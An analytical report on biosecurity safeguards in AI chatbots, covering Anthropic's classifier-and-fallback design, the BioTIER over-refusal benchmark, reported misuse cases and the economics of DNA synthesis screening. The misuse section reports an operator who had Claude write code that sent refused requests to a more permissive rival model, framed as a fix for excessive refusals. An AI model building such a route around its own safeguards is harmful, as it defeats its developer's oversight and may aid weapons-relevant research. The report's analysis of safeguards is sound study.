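A company that adds biological safeguards to a chatbot has to decide which customers will get worse answers. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, but made the unusually drastic choice to block almost all biology questions, including those from students, patients, doctors and drug researchers.

Anthropic has since narrowed the block and started selling Fable's full biological abilities to vetted customers. The original block was a real sacrifice in a market the company badly wants, but it also let Anthropic start selling Fable for everything else, and much of the burden fell on biologists.

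### How the safeguards work

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding prompts that get past this training. Companies therefore add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers separately from the main model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company writes rules for what to block and allow, develops training data from those rules, and trains the classifier on the data.

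When a classifier detects a forbidden topic, the company can refuse to answer or send the request to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Someone who asks Fable about virology gets an answer from one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models, along with a notice of the switch.

A person can also split a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless, so companies monitor accounts over time. Anthropic announced in June that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days for this purpose.

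OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also run managed-access programmes, which lift some of these restrictions for vetted users, according to The Irish Times.

### From a blanket block to vetted access

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model under different safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone and Mythos only to vetted organisations.

In September 2026, The Irish Times reported that Fable would fall back to Opus 4.8 for "most requests related to biology and chemistry". That wording matches Anthropic's June launch announcement, but it was already out of date because Anthropic had replaced both the classifier and the fallback model on 7 August.

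| Stage | Public users of Fable | Vetted biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 launch, 9 June | Most biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 4.8 | Anthropic promises access for a small number of researchers |
| New classifier, 7 August | Far fewer fallbacks on everyday questions; professional research goes to Opus 5 | Anthropic is still preparing the programme |
| Fable 5.1 launch, September | Life-science research still goes to Opus models | The first participants have joined; access is for US organisations only |
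| Fable 5.2 launch | Safeguards still intervene on some tasks | Researchers can apply for Mythos 5.2 |

In Anthropic's own tests, the August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the improvement more narrowly, as applying to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. The update therefore helped patients trying to understand lab results much more than it helped scientists designing molecules.

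Fable 5 was also unavailable for about 18 days soon after its launch because the US government placed export controls on it and Mythos 5. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* reports that the government had found a way around the models' safeguards, and mentions biological and chemical weapons among the misuses the safeguards were meant to prevent. But according to the technology site DIGIT, Anthropic said the bypass involved software vulnerabilities, so biology seems to have had no direct part in the suspension.

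### What users complained about

Fable's launch drew a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that the model would reroute some questions to another, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Scientists have another reason to dislike these fallbacks, because if a classifier intervenes halfway through an analysis, two models will have produced the result, and someone repeating the work may get a different mixture. *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, advises researchers to record every fallback and repeat any important analysis.

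Complaints about excessive caution began before Fable. Teran (2026) reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for NTI, that interviews suggest safeguards "often restrict benevolent use" of AI agents in computational biology. The interviews ended by 1 April, when Anthropic's filters were much narrower. Teran doesn't say how many people complained or how much work they lost, so the interviews are evidence of a problem but don't show how large it is.

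Classifiers block many harmless requests partly because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives a million biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others will block 95 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, so about one blocked request in 210 is dangerous. If the developer removes 85% of the false alarms without missing any more dangerous requests, about 3,000 false alarms remain, and about one blocked request in 33 is dangerous.

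Anthropic also deliberately blocked a margin of questions that were very probably harmless, in case dangerous ones were among them. The August update reduced that margin. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the update reduced safety.

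Better classifiers can't remove the difficulty entirely, because so much of biology is dual use. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. A filter applied only to the question can't detect how the person intends to use the answer.

### What the block cost

Anthropic says its priority in June was to release Fable safely and soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the company refined the classifier. In early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback of any kind, including for cybersecurity. A blanket block on biology therefore affected much less use than a delay would have.

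Commercial pressure can thus make a company more restrictive in one field, when a crude filter there lets it sell everything else sooner. But the 95% figure doesn't show how unevenly the biology filter affected users, since a virologist might trigger it all day while a software developer might never do so.

The small share of sessions also understates what biology is worth to Anthropic. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads its life-science work, said he wanted scientists to use Claude for "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life-science work (Newsio, *Anthropic launches Claude Life Sciences to give researchers an AI efficiency boost*, 2025). The company has since bought Coefficient Bio, a drug-discovery start-up. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, published while the block on research was in force, called an access programme for scientists one of the company's highest priorities.

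OpenAI had a head start with those customers. In April 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery, to vetted users. Teran lists Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific among its early partners. A drug company that found Fable unusable in June could apply to OpenAI for a specialised model. This gave Anthropic a reason to hurry, though it doesn't show that Anthropic lost any particular contract.

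How much a biologist loses from a fallback depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents that isn't specific to biology, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. The gap was much smaller in a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, where Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

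A small gap between the two models is good for the drug designer, but it weakens the fallback as a safeguard, because switching models protects people only if the second model is much less useful to an attacker. When the two are nearly equal, protection has to come from the safeguards on Opus.

Opus is still useful to many life-science customers. In Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, Andrew White of Edison Scientific calls Opus 4.5 "a great choice for computational biology", and that model is older than either fallback model. Anthropic probably kept customers it would have lost by refusing outright.

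The safeguards have other drawbacks. Classifiers use computing power, though Anthropic didn't say how much in its August announcement. Keeping business traffic for 30 days may worry a drug company with secret compounds. After customers objected to the policy, Anthropic developed a system that stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls, and let eligible customers go without retention until the system was ready.

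### Measuring refusals with BioTIER

The early complaints about Fable came from users of one model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen experts with PhD-level knowledge wrote its 542 prompts by hand and approved them by consensus over three rounds. SecureBio divides the prompts into three sets:

- 249 concern the most hazardous information, which models should refuse to give anyone.
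- 149 concern dual-use research, which models should refuse to discuss with the public but should discuss with vetted researchers.
- 144 are harmless, though some come close to risky topics, and models should always answer them.

The refusal score, which combines the first two sets, ranged from under 10% for the least cautious model to almost 100% for the most cautious. No open-weight model refused even half of the prompts it should have.

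Models differed much less on the harmless prompts. Many answered all of them, and the lowest score was 75%. The most cautious models scored somewhat lower, mostly because they refused questions close to dangerous topics. But during the three months when SecureBio was finishing the work, Google tightened the filters on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the model's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% with no loss on harmless ones. Over the same period, the refusal scores of GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell, while that of Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed.

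SecureBio concludes that over-refusal of legitimate science is a problem in only a minority of models. That seems to conflict with Teran's interviews, but BioTIER can't fully measure what professionals lose. If a vaccine researcher without special access asks a question from the dual-use set, the benchmark counts a refusal as correct. This is sensible for a public chatbot, but it means a model could get a perfect score and still be useless to the people with the most to lose from a strict filter.

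BioTIER also doesn't yet test how well the safeguards resist attempts to get round them, and it covers only English. The changes over three months are a further problem for companies that want to match their rivals' caution, because a comparison made in spring may be wrong by summer even if nobody has announced a new policy.

SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed models in capability. It warns that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. If that estimate is right, a strict filter on a closed model mainly delays an attacker who can wait for open models to catch up.

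### How a safeguard becomes a product

Managed access lets a company recover some of the business it loses by being cautious. In the earlier two-firm example, a firm that keeps its restrictions loses 3 to a rival that drops them. Suppose selling the restricted abilities to vetted customers cuts that loss to 1. Before counting harm, dropping the restrictions is then worth 2 to a firm instead of 4, so the firm gains by restricting once it bears more than 2 of the harm from its own release. Liability or public pressure that was too weak before might now be enough.

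Drug companies are natural first customers because they have money and already control who handles dangerous materials. The easiest customers to vet are therefore often the most profitable. The Irish Times quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that because these companies have their own protocols, "we can piggyback on those protocols".

Biotechnology companies may also want the vetted version for its abilities. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold for the company's own protein experts. It also reports that nearly half of Mythos 5.1's designs, which outside laboratories tested, worked as binders across 12 targets, compared with a typical 10–15%. Ordinary Fable users can't buy these abilities, so a place in the programme gives a biotechnology company a competitive advantage.

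Judging by its prices, Anthropic doesn't seem to charge extra for permission. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same at launch, $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) and $50 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40. Anthropic benefits from the additional customers and close relationships with them.

A company that earns money from vetted access has less reason to loosen its public filter, which helps safety. But it also has less reason to fix false alarms, because frustrated professionals may apply for the paid programme. Anthropic's August update is evidence against the company exploiting this incentive, since it improved the public model before the programme was widely available. However, the update left professional research blocked, and Anthropic can sell access for that work.

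The slow start shut out many researchers. In June, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to join within weeks. By September it had enrolled its first participants, all from US organisations, and was working with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad. Laboratories elsewhere could be ineligible even if their security was excellent.

Money alone doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announces 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for laboratories led by academic or non-profit researchers worldwide, but biologists and chemists in those laboratories still get only Opus for their research. Two-person start-ups and independent scientists can't get the subscriptions. They would probably also struggle to prove that they are safe to trust, because vetting relies partly on an institution's reputation and controls.

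Teran observes that specialised products from Anthropic and OpenAI are concentrating advanced biological abilities in managed-access programmes for businesses. Subsidised vetting of small laboratories by a body that doesn't sell models would reduce this concentration. It would also weaken the suspicion that a company rejected an applicant for commercial reasons.

### Five cases of possible misuse

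In September 2026, Anthropic published some evidence that its restrictions affect more than students and drug designers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. All of the scientists hid their locations, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their countries.

| What the user wanted | What the safeguards did |
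|---|---|
| Help with a grant application to make a human virus more harmful, for work at a military institute | Blocked the requests |
| Help over several weeks with planning experiments on a lethal animal virus | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
| A grant application on how a group of viruses evades immunity | Let it through, and Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
| A system for designing molecules based on venom, with medical aims | Let most of it through |
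| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Let most of it through |

The classifiers performed best on the subjects they were built for. In the second case, Anthropic judges that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help. The toxin work went through by design, because Anthropic had built the classifier to help stop novices from making known weapons of catastrophic scale. None of the cases involved Fable or Mythos, so they don't test the stricter filters.

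The first case is also the clearest evidence in this field that users refused by one company's model can turn to another's. The scientists were customers of a reseller's platform, whose operator responded to the blocks by sending refused requests to a competitor's more permissive model. The operator had Claude write much of the code for this, describing the task as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the written results.

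Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and all five projects could also have produced medicines or better defences against disease. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, partly because it was uncertain of their aims. Withholding the names is fair to the scientists, but it prevents outsiders from checking Anthropic's interpretation. In a wider review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

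The cases are good evidence that scientists doing sensitive work want American models enough to evade controls, but weaker evidence that the controls prevent weapons from being developed. Anthropic itself concludes that filters can't separate good from bad uses of such research, and that it can offer the most advanced abilities safely only through trusted access. The argument is sound within its limits, but Anthropic sells trusted access and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

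A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks after the disclosure argues that stronger safeguards on frontier models "probably won't forestall biological threats". The bioengineer considers the decisive tools to be specialised models for tasks such as predicting protein folding, which cost far less to build, and would put more effort into screening DNA orders and preparing for pandemics.

This is a good reason not to rely on chatbot filters alone, but language models and specialised biology models now overlap more than it implies. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 ran protein-design tools without human help and matched or beat skilled operators. Its Mythos-class models also outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy. A filter on the language model can therefore keep unskilled users from getting the help they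 need to use specialised tools, even though an expert could run those tools alone.

### Rivals fund a British laboratory

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million. Companies have committed up to £200 million, mostly in services, according to the announcement carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

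Credits cost a company less than cash, because a company that sells its services at a profit spends less than £100 million to provide £100 million worth of them, and unused credits cost it very little. The laboratory's scientists will also become experienced users of the companies' models. Still, the contribution could be worth a great deal to the public, since a laboratory that needs large amounts of computing would otherwise have to pay for it.

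The money doesn't much change either company's incentive to keep its safeguards. The announcement doesn't tie contributions to how strictly a company filters its models, or penalise a company for relaxing its safeguards. Suppose that, in the two-firm example, the laboratory's work led to earlier detection and faster vaccines, which halved the expected harm of each unrestricted release from 6 to 3. If both firms dropped their restrictions, the harm to the rest of the world would fall from 8 to 4. But a firm's own share of the harm from its release would also fall, from 1 to 0.5, so it would have slightly less reason to be careful.

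The publicity benefits everyone involved. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes Britain's strategy as an attempt to stay relevant as an "honest broker" while it lags behind the United States and China in building models. The companies gain goodwill with a government that may later regulate them. Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to advise the prime minister on AI, praised the government's foresight.

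The laboratory could affect incentives more directly if it took on work outside its initial plans. A body with trusted access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could run the same confidential tests on all three and publish comparable results, so that each company could see how careful the others were. The government could also require companies to maintain a minimum level of protection to stay in the partnership. A company that quietly relaxed its filters would then risk being publicly exposed and removed from the partnership.

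## Screening DNA orders: who pays for the checks

DNA makers pay for one of the main safeguards against the misuse of biological AI, though few of them build AI themselves. This safeguard, synthesis screening, means checking what each customer orders and who the customer is. The checks take staff time and delay some sales, and a rival who skips them avoids both. These costs are easier to measure than the cost of withholding an AI model, so screening is a good test of how far profit discourages caution.

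### Why a design has to pass through a DNA maker

A design from a biological AI model is only a text file. Turning it into a protein or a virus requires physical DNA, which laboratories usually order from a company that makes it to specification.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (Institute for Progress, 2026), an essay by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, argues that DNA orders are the best place to stop an attack. The staff and their research partners considered more than 200 alternatives, from pipettes to safety cabinets. A DNA maker sees the sequence a buyer wants, while a pipette seller learns almost nothing about what the buyer plans to do. Gene-length DNA is also hard to make well, and only about 200 companies worldwide sell it.

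Sentinel Bio funds work on screening, so it has a stake in this conclusion. The reasoning is convincing when someone starts from a computer design, but weaker when they already have a live pathogen and want to alter it, which the essay treats as a comparably important problem. Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, also bypass the mail-order companies, though few laboratories have one yet.

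### How the checks work

Screening software compares each ordered sequence with a database of DNA from dangerous pathogens and toxins. When it finds a match, a specialist often has to judge whether the ordered sequence is a real concern, because the software also flags harmless ones. If the concern remains, the company investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. This can mean reading the customer's publications, confirming where they work and searching sanctions lists.

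Screening software is now cheap compared with the people needed to use it. The Institute for Progress essay points to free tools that check thousands of letters of DNA per second. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019), written by two employees of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, reported that interpreting the software's results generally took someone with a PhD in bioinformatics. *AI to screen DNA orders*, Acelas's funding proposal for automating the work, reports that a flagged order can take trained staff several hours. It also cites a 2015 estimate that 87% of screening time goes on following up with customers whose orders the software has flagged.

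### What screening costs

Suppose a DNA maker fills 10,000 orders a year at $100 each and keeps 10%, or $100,000, as profit before paying for any checks. The price is realistic, since the Institute for Progress essay puts a typical gene-length order at $70 to $210. The margin is invented, because public figures on what DNA makers earn per order are hard to find. If the software flags 5% of orders (also an invented figure) and each takes half an hour to review at $60 an hour, the company spends 500 × $30 = $15,000 on reviews. That is $1.50 per order, or 15% of its profit.

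The result depends heavily on how long a review takes, and estimates vary widely. The Institute for Progress essay cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 by hand and $1.18 with the help of AI, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. At the other extreme, three hours of staff time would cost $180.

| Cost of reviewing one flagged order | Cost for 500 flagged orders | Cost per order sold | Share of profit |
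|---|---|---|---|
| $1.18 (customer check with AI) | $590 | $0.06 | 0.6% |
| $14.04 (customer check by hand) | $7,020 | $0.70 | 7% |
| $30 (half an hour) | $15,000 | $1.50 | 15% |
| $180 (three hours) | $90,000 | $9.00 | 90% |

These figures are probably for different tasks. The study measured a standard background check, whereas an order that takes hours to check may need several rounds of questions about an unusual project. The table also covers only flagged orders. If the company checks every new customer by hand, the $14.04 cost exceeds its $10 profit on a first order, but averages about $1.40 an order for a customer who places ten.

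For a more profitable company, with a margin of 30%, the $15,000 would be 5% of profit. But DNA has become far cheaper. According to the essay, scientists spent $300,000 synthesising one viral genome in 2002, and the materials would now cost less than $1,000. Specialists' wages haven't fallen to match. If the price in the example dropped to $50 and the margin stayed at 10%, the same reviews would take 30% of the profit.

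Diggans and Leproust similarly warned in 2019 that screening costs stay fairly fixed as DNA gets cheaper, and that companies with thin margins or few orders had strong reasons not to screen. They gave no figures for those margins. Free software has since removed part of the problem, and AI could remove more of it by making reviews cheaper. A tenfold cut in the cost of a review would offset a tenfold fall in the price of DNA.

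### How a firm that skips the checks can undercut one that doesn't

In the half-hour example, a company that screens spends $91.50 on each order and earns $8.50. A rival that doesn't screen spends $90, so it can charge $98.50 and earn the same $8.50.

Many buyers wouldn't switch suppliers for a 1.5% discount. DNA makers compete on quality and delivery time as well as price, according to *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI). For long or complicated sequences, screening is a small part of the cost. The discount probably matters more for simple DNA bought in bulk.

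A rival that doesn't screen can also ship every order immediately and take the orders that a careful company turns away. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive of a DNA maker that screens, warns that "providers that skip screening may win the order".

Companies would have more reason to screen orders if they expected to pay for the harm their DNA caused. But no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, and without good records investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker. As in the two-firm example, a company has little reason to prevent harm from its sales when that harm falls mostly on others.

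### Why voluntary screening leaves a gap

Most of the industry screens anyway. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Several of the largest DNA makers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and the US health department published voluntary guidance in 2010. Consortium members agree to screen sequences and customers, and alert each other to especially worrying orders.

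NTI estimates that consortium members hold about 80% of the world market, so about one order in five probably goes unscreened. This figure is rough because some companies outside the consortium also screen and some members may do it badly. Still, it suggests the profit pressure is weaker than the example implies, at least for large companies, which can spread the fixed costs over more orders and have more to lose from a scandal. Hovde and colleagues report a view in the industry that even a near miss could badly damage every DNA maker's reputation.

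The remaining fifth matters more than its size suggests, because anyone who wants to avoid the checks will look for a company that doesn't make them. The Sentinel Bio authors therefore count companies instead of orders, and want more than 80% of companies to screen by 2030. In their model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% of companies achieves almost nothing, but the benefits grow quickly once coverage passes 50–60%.

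The model assumes that attackers often can't tell which companies screen, so not every company has to. An attacker then risks being caught and reported with each order. The paper compares this to hidden trackers in cars, which it says sharply reduced thefts in American cities although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is encouraging, but car thieves are numerous and their behaviour is easy to measure, whereas nobody has data on how would-be bioterrorists respond to the risk of being caught.

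There is also some evidence that companies that screen don't always do it well. A 2025 test suggested that many DNA makers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks, though other experts disputed its methods. The Sentinel Bio authors say that several unpublished studies, one of which they worked on, support the general finding. There are good security reasons for keeping those studies private, but outsiders therefore can't check the claim.

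### Rules attached to federal money

The US government first used its research budget to encourage screening. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework for buying synthetic DNA. Anyone receiving federal money for life-science research could buy it only from companies that followed the framework's screening rules, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office. Companies simply declared that they complied.

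Even so, the framework made screening commercially useful. The Institute for Progress essay describes a German DNA maker that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

In the example, a company that screens all 10,000 orders earns $85,000 after paying for the checks. If it stops screening, it earns $10 on each order it keeps but loses every customer with federal money. It earns more this way only if those customers place fewer than 15% of its orders. A company that sells mainly to universities will therefore screen, but one that sells only to private firms has no financial reason to.

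On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came 15 months after his deadline, and in the meantime companies had to guess what the rules would be. On 2 October 2026, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a stricter standard would apply from 13 October. Companies would have to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they didn't resemble anything on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but still hadn't published it.

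Such delays are themselves expensive. Hovde and colleagues interviewed DNA makers and their customers, and nearly all said the biggest cost of screening was not knowing what would count as good enough. Companies feared spending more than their competitors, and scientists didn't know which orders might be flagged or what paperwork would clear them.

The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements:

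- Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The 2010 guidance started at 200 nucleotides.
- Suppliers must also check who their customers are, tell the authorities about flagged orders and store their records for eight years or more.
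- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use.

NIST will test suppliers instead of relying on the suppliers' own declarations. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. Much of the responsibility for enforcement therefore falls on buyers, who have a lot to lose by choosing an uncertified supplier to save $1.50.

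The policy still leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. NTI says nothing requires suppliers that serve both covered and uncovered customers to screen the uncovered ones. A later administration can also rewrite the policy, and NIST needs funding to do its part.

Certification may also help attackers. Buyers need to know which suppliers are certified, but the Sentinel Bio paper warns that a public list of companies that screen also makes it easier to identify those that don't. A law requiring every supplier to screen would largely avoid this, because no supplier could legally fill an unscreened order.

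### The bills in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026, joined by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require DNA makers to screen orders and customers, and would set up a programme at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill would cover every company, including foreign ones, that sells to American customers, and would use audits and adversarial tests to check compliance.

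Fleetwood's *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, a newsletter article hostile to the bill, gives the maximum penalties as $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. The company in the example saves $15,000 a year by not screening. A $750,000 fine would outweigh that saving if the company had more than a 2% chance of paying it each year. A company with a hundred times as many orders would save $1.5 million a year, so a single fine might not deter it, although losing its customers' trust probably would.

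A narrower bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would direct NIST to develop technical standards. Clear standards would reduce the uncertainty that companies complain about. But unless a law also required companies to meet them, a firm could still save money by not screening.

As of 12 November 2026, Congress had not passed S. 3741 or H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill that NTI wants lawmakers to merge with S. 3741. NTI hoped for a combined law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

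California is considering its own requirement, Assembly Bill 1864. Gammack welcomes the effort but prefers a national law, because different rules in each state would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain and the EU have also relied mainly on voluntary screening, but both are moving towards requiring it. According to the Institute for Progress essay, Britain has made mandatory screening a priority in its biological security strategy, and the EU's proposed Biotech Act includes screening even though the package is largely deregulatory. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* warns that uneven practice across Europe raises the risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which business moves wherever the rules are weakest.

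The main British evidence is a cost-benefit analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. The centre estimates that each £1 spent on mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits, mostly from avoiding pandemics and other biological incidents, with a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. These figures imply costs of about £60 million a year and benefits of about £210 million. In *Genetics*, a written answer to Parliament in February 2026, the minister Vallance (2026) said that the centre had been asked to present the analysis to officials.

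The costs are much easier to estimate than the benefits, which depend on how likely an attack is and how often screening would prevent one. Screening would still pay for itself if the true benefits were a third of the estimate, but it would lose money if they were a tenth, and nobody can rule out an error that large for an event that has never happened.

American rules may spread abroad without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, as the German supplier did. But this gives them no reason to screen orders from customers elsewhere, and about a third of the makers of gene-length DNA are in China.

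### Why AI companies support a rule that DNA makers would pay for

An open letter published on 3 June 2026 urged Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress organised the letter, which had 69 signatories, according to NSCEB (2026), the newsletter of a national commission on biotechnology. The heads of four AI developers signed it: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Other signatories included scientists, former security officials and, according to the foundation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), leaders of American DNA makers.

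The signatories warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from biological weapons will erode. Three weeks later, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, quoted this passage in a letter to the White House science office.

The charitable explanation for AI companies' support of screening is that they know their own safeguards are incomplete. A filter on Claude or ChatGPT doesn't stop anyone from using an open-weight model, but screening applies to a DNA order whichever model helped to design it. An AI company that sincerely wanted to prevent an attack would have good reason to support screening, and would do so.

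A sceptic would point out that supporting the rule costs the AI companies almost nothing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, notes that the companies' own technology has helped create the threat. The letter lets them look responsible while another industry does the screening, and effective screening would make it easier to argue for fewer restrictions on AI. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that Vice President JD Vance has urged scepticism about large technology companies that ask for regulation, because regulation can crush start-ups. CSIS, a think tank, still considers the calls for more biosecurity justified.

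A shared credential for biologists might also save AI companies money. They already vet biologists for access to their restricted models, and DNA makers vet many of the same people. Sentinel Bio is supporting work on a credential that a scientist could earn once and use with both.

Both explanations predict that the companies would sign, so we can't tell from the letter alone which is right. Their willingness to accept limits on themselves is better evidence. Anthropic blocked its best public model from answering most biology questions, and it has promised to keep its main biological safeguards whatever its rivals do. OpenAI has called for shared standards that would bind AI developers too. This suggests the companies see DNA screening as an addition to their own precautions. The sceptical explanation would gain support if one of them cited a new screening law as a reason to loosen its filters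 before anyone had shown that the screening worked.

### Why some DNA makers want to be regulated

DNA makers that already screen have a simpler reason to support a law. It would impose the same cost on their rivals. In the example, a company that screens voluntarily can't add $1.50 to its price without losing business to one that doesn't screen. If every company has to screen, they can all pass the cost on to buyers by raising prices about that much. On a $100 order this is 1.5%, similar to the security fee on an American air ticket, which is about 2% of the average domestic fare.

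Much of the cost would then fall on research budgets, and so partly on the taxpayers who fund them. That seems fair, since the public gets most of the protection. Scientists would also lose some time to paperwork, which isn't included in the price.

Mandatory records would also make it easier to trace misused DNA to the company that sold it, so careless companies would face a greater risk of being sued or prosecuted.

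The cynical explanation is regulatory capture, in which established companies help write rules that keep out new competitors. Some compliance costs are the same for every company, so smaller companies pay more per order. If certification and record-keeping cost $100,000 a year (another invented figure), that adds $10 an order for a company with 10,000 orders, which is its entire profit per order in the example, but only 10 cents for a company with a million orders.

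Hovde and colleagues consider capture unlikely. Four companies (IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control a large part of the bulk market, but they compete fiercely, and economies of scale in manufacturing are a far bigger barrier to newcomers than screening is. Screening is a minor expense for the dozens of smaller companies that make specialised DNA. They can use free screening software, and those that work closely with each customer already know who their customers are.

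These arguments are good on the cost of screening but weaker on the cost of proving to the government that a company screens. Hovde and colleagues published their paper before the November policy added verified software and eight-year records. They also relied partly on interviews with companies that favour a mandate. Hopkins supports enforceable rules but lists capture among the main challenges. Congress could reduce the danger by having NIST verify at least one free screening tool and by letting very small suppliers file simpler paperwork, which Hovde and colleagues also suggest.

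### Publishing a weakness in the screening

A Microsoft-led study published in Science in October 2025 found that AI protein-design tools could produce versions of hazardous sequences that screening software missed. The software's developers have since largely fixed this weakness.

DNA makers needed to know about the weakness the study found, and other scientists needed enough detail to check the result, but publishing that detail could have helped an attacker. The researchers involved the industry early. James Diggans of Twist and Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) wrote a related paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, with Wittmann and other colleagues.

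In Science, the team described the problem and the remedy in general terms but withheld the most sensitive data and code. They gave these to IBBIS, which controls access to them. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and experts review each request. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running.

The authors therefore got a paper in a leading journal without releasing everything. Nature had also let DeepMind withhold the code for AlphaFold 3, but in that case even one of the paper's reviewers couldn't get it. Under the IBBIS arrangement, a qualified critic can check the work, and someone other than the authors decides who qualifies.

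It may be harder to persuade the developers of biological models to do the same. The Microsoft team was reporting a flaw, and most readers needed to know only that it existed and that software makers were fixing it. A university group gets much of its credit from people who download its model, and it may have no endowment to pay for vetting those users.

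## United States policy: biotechnology as a race with China

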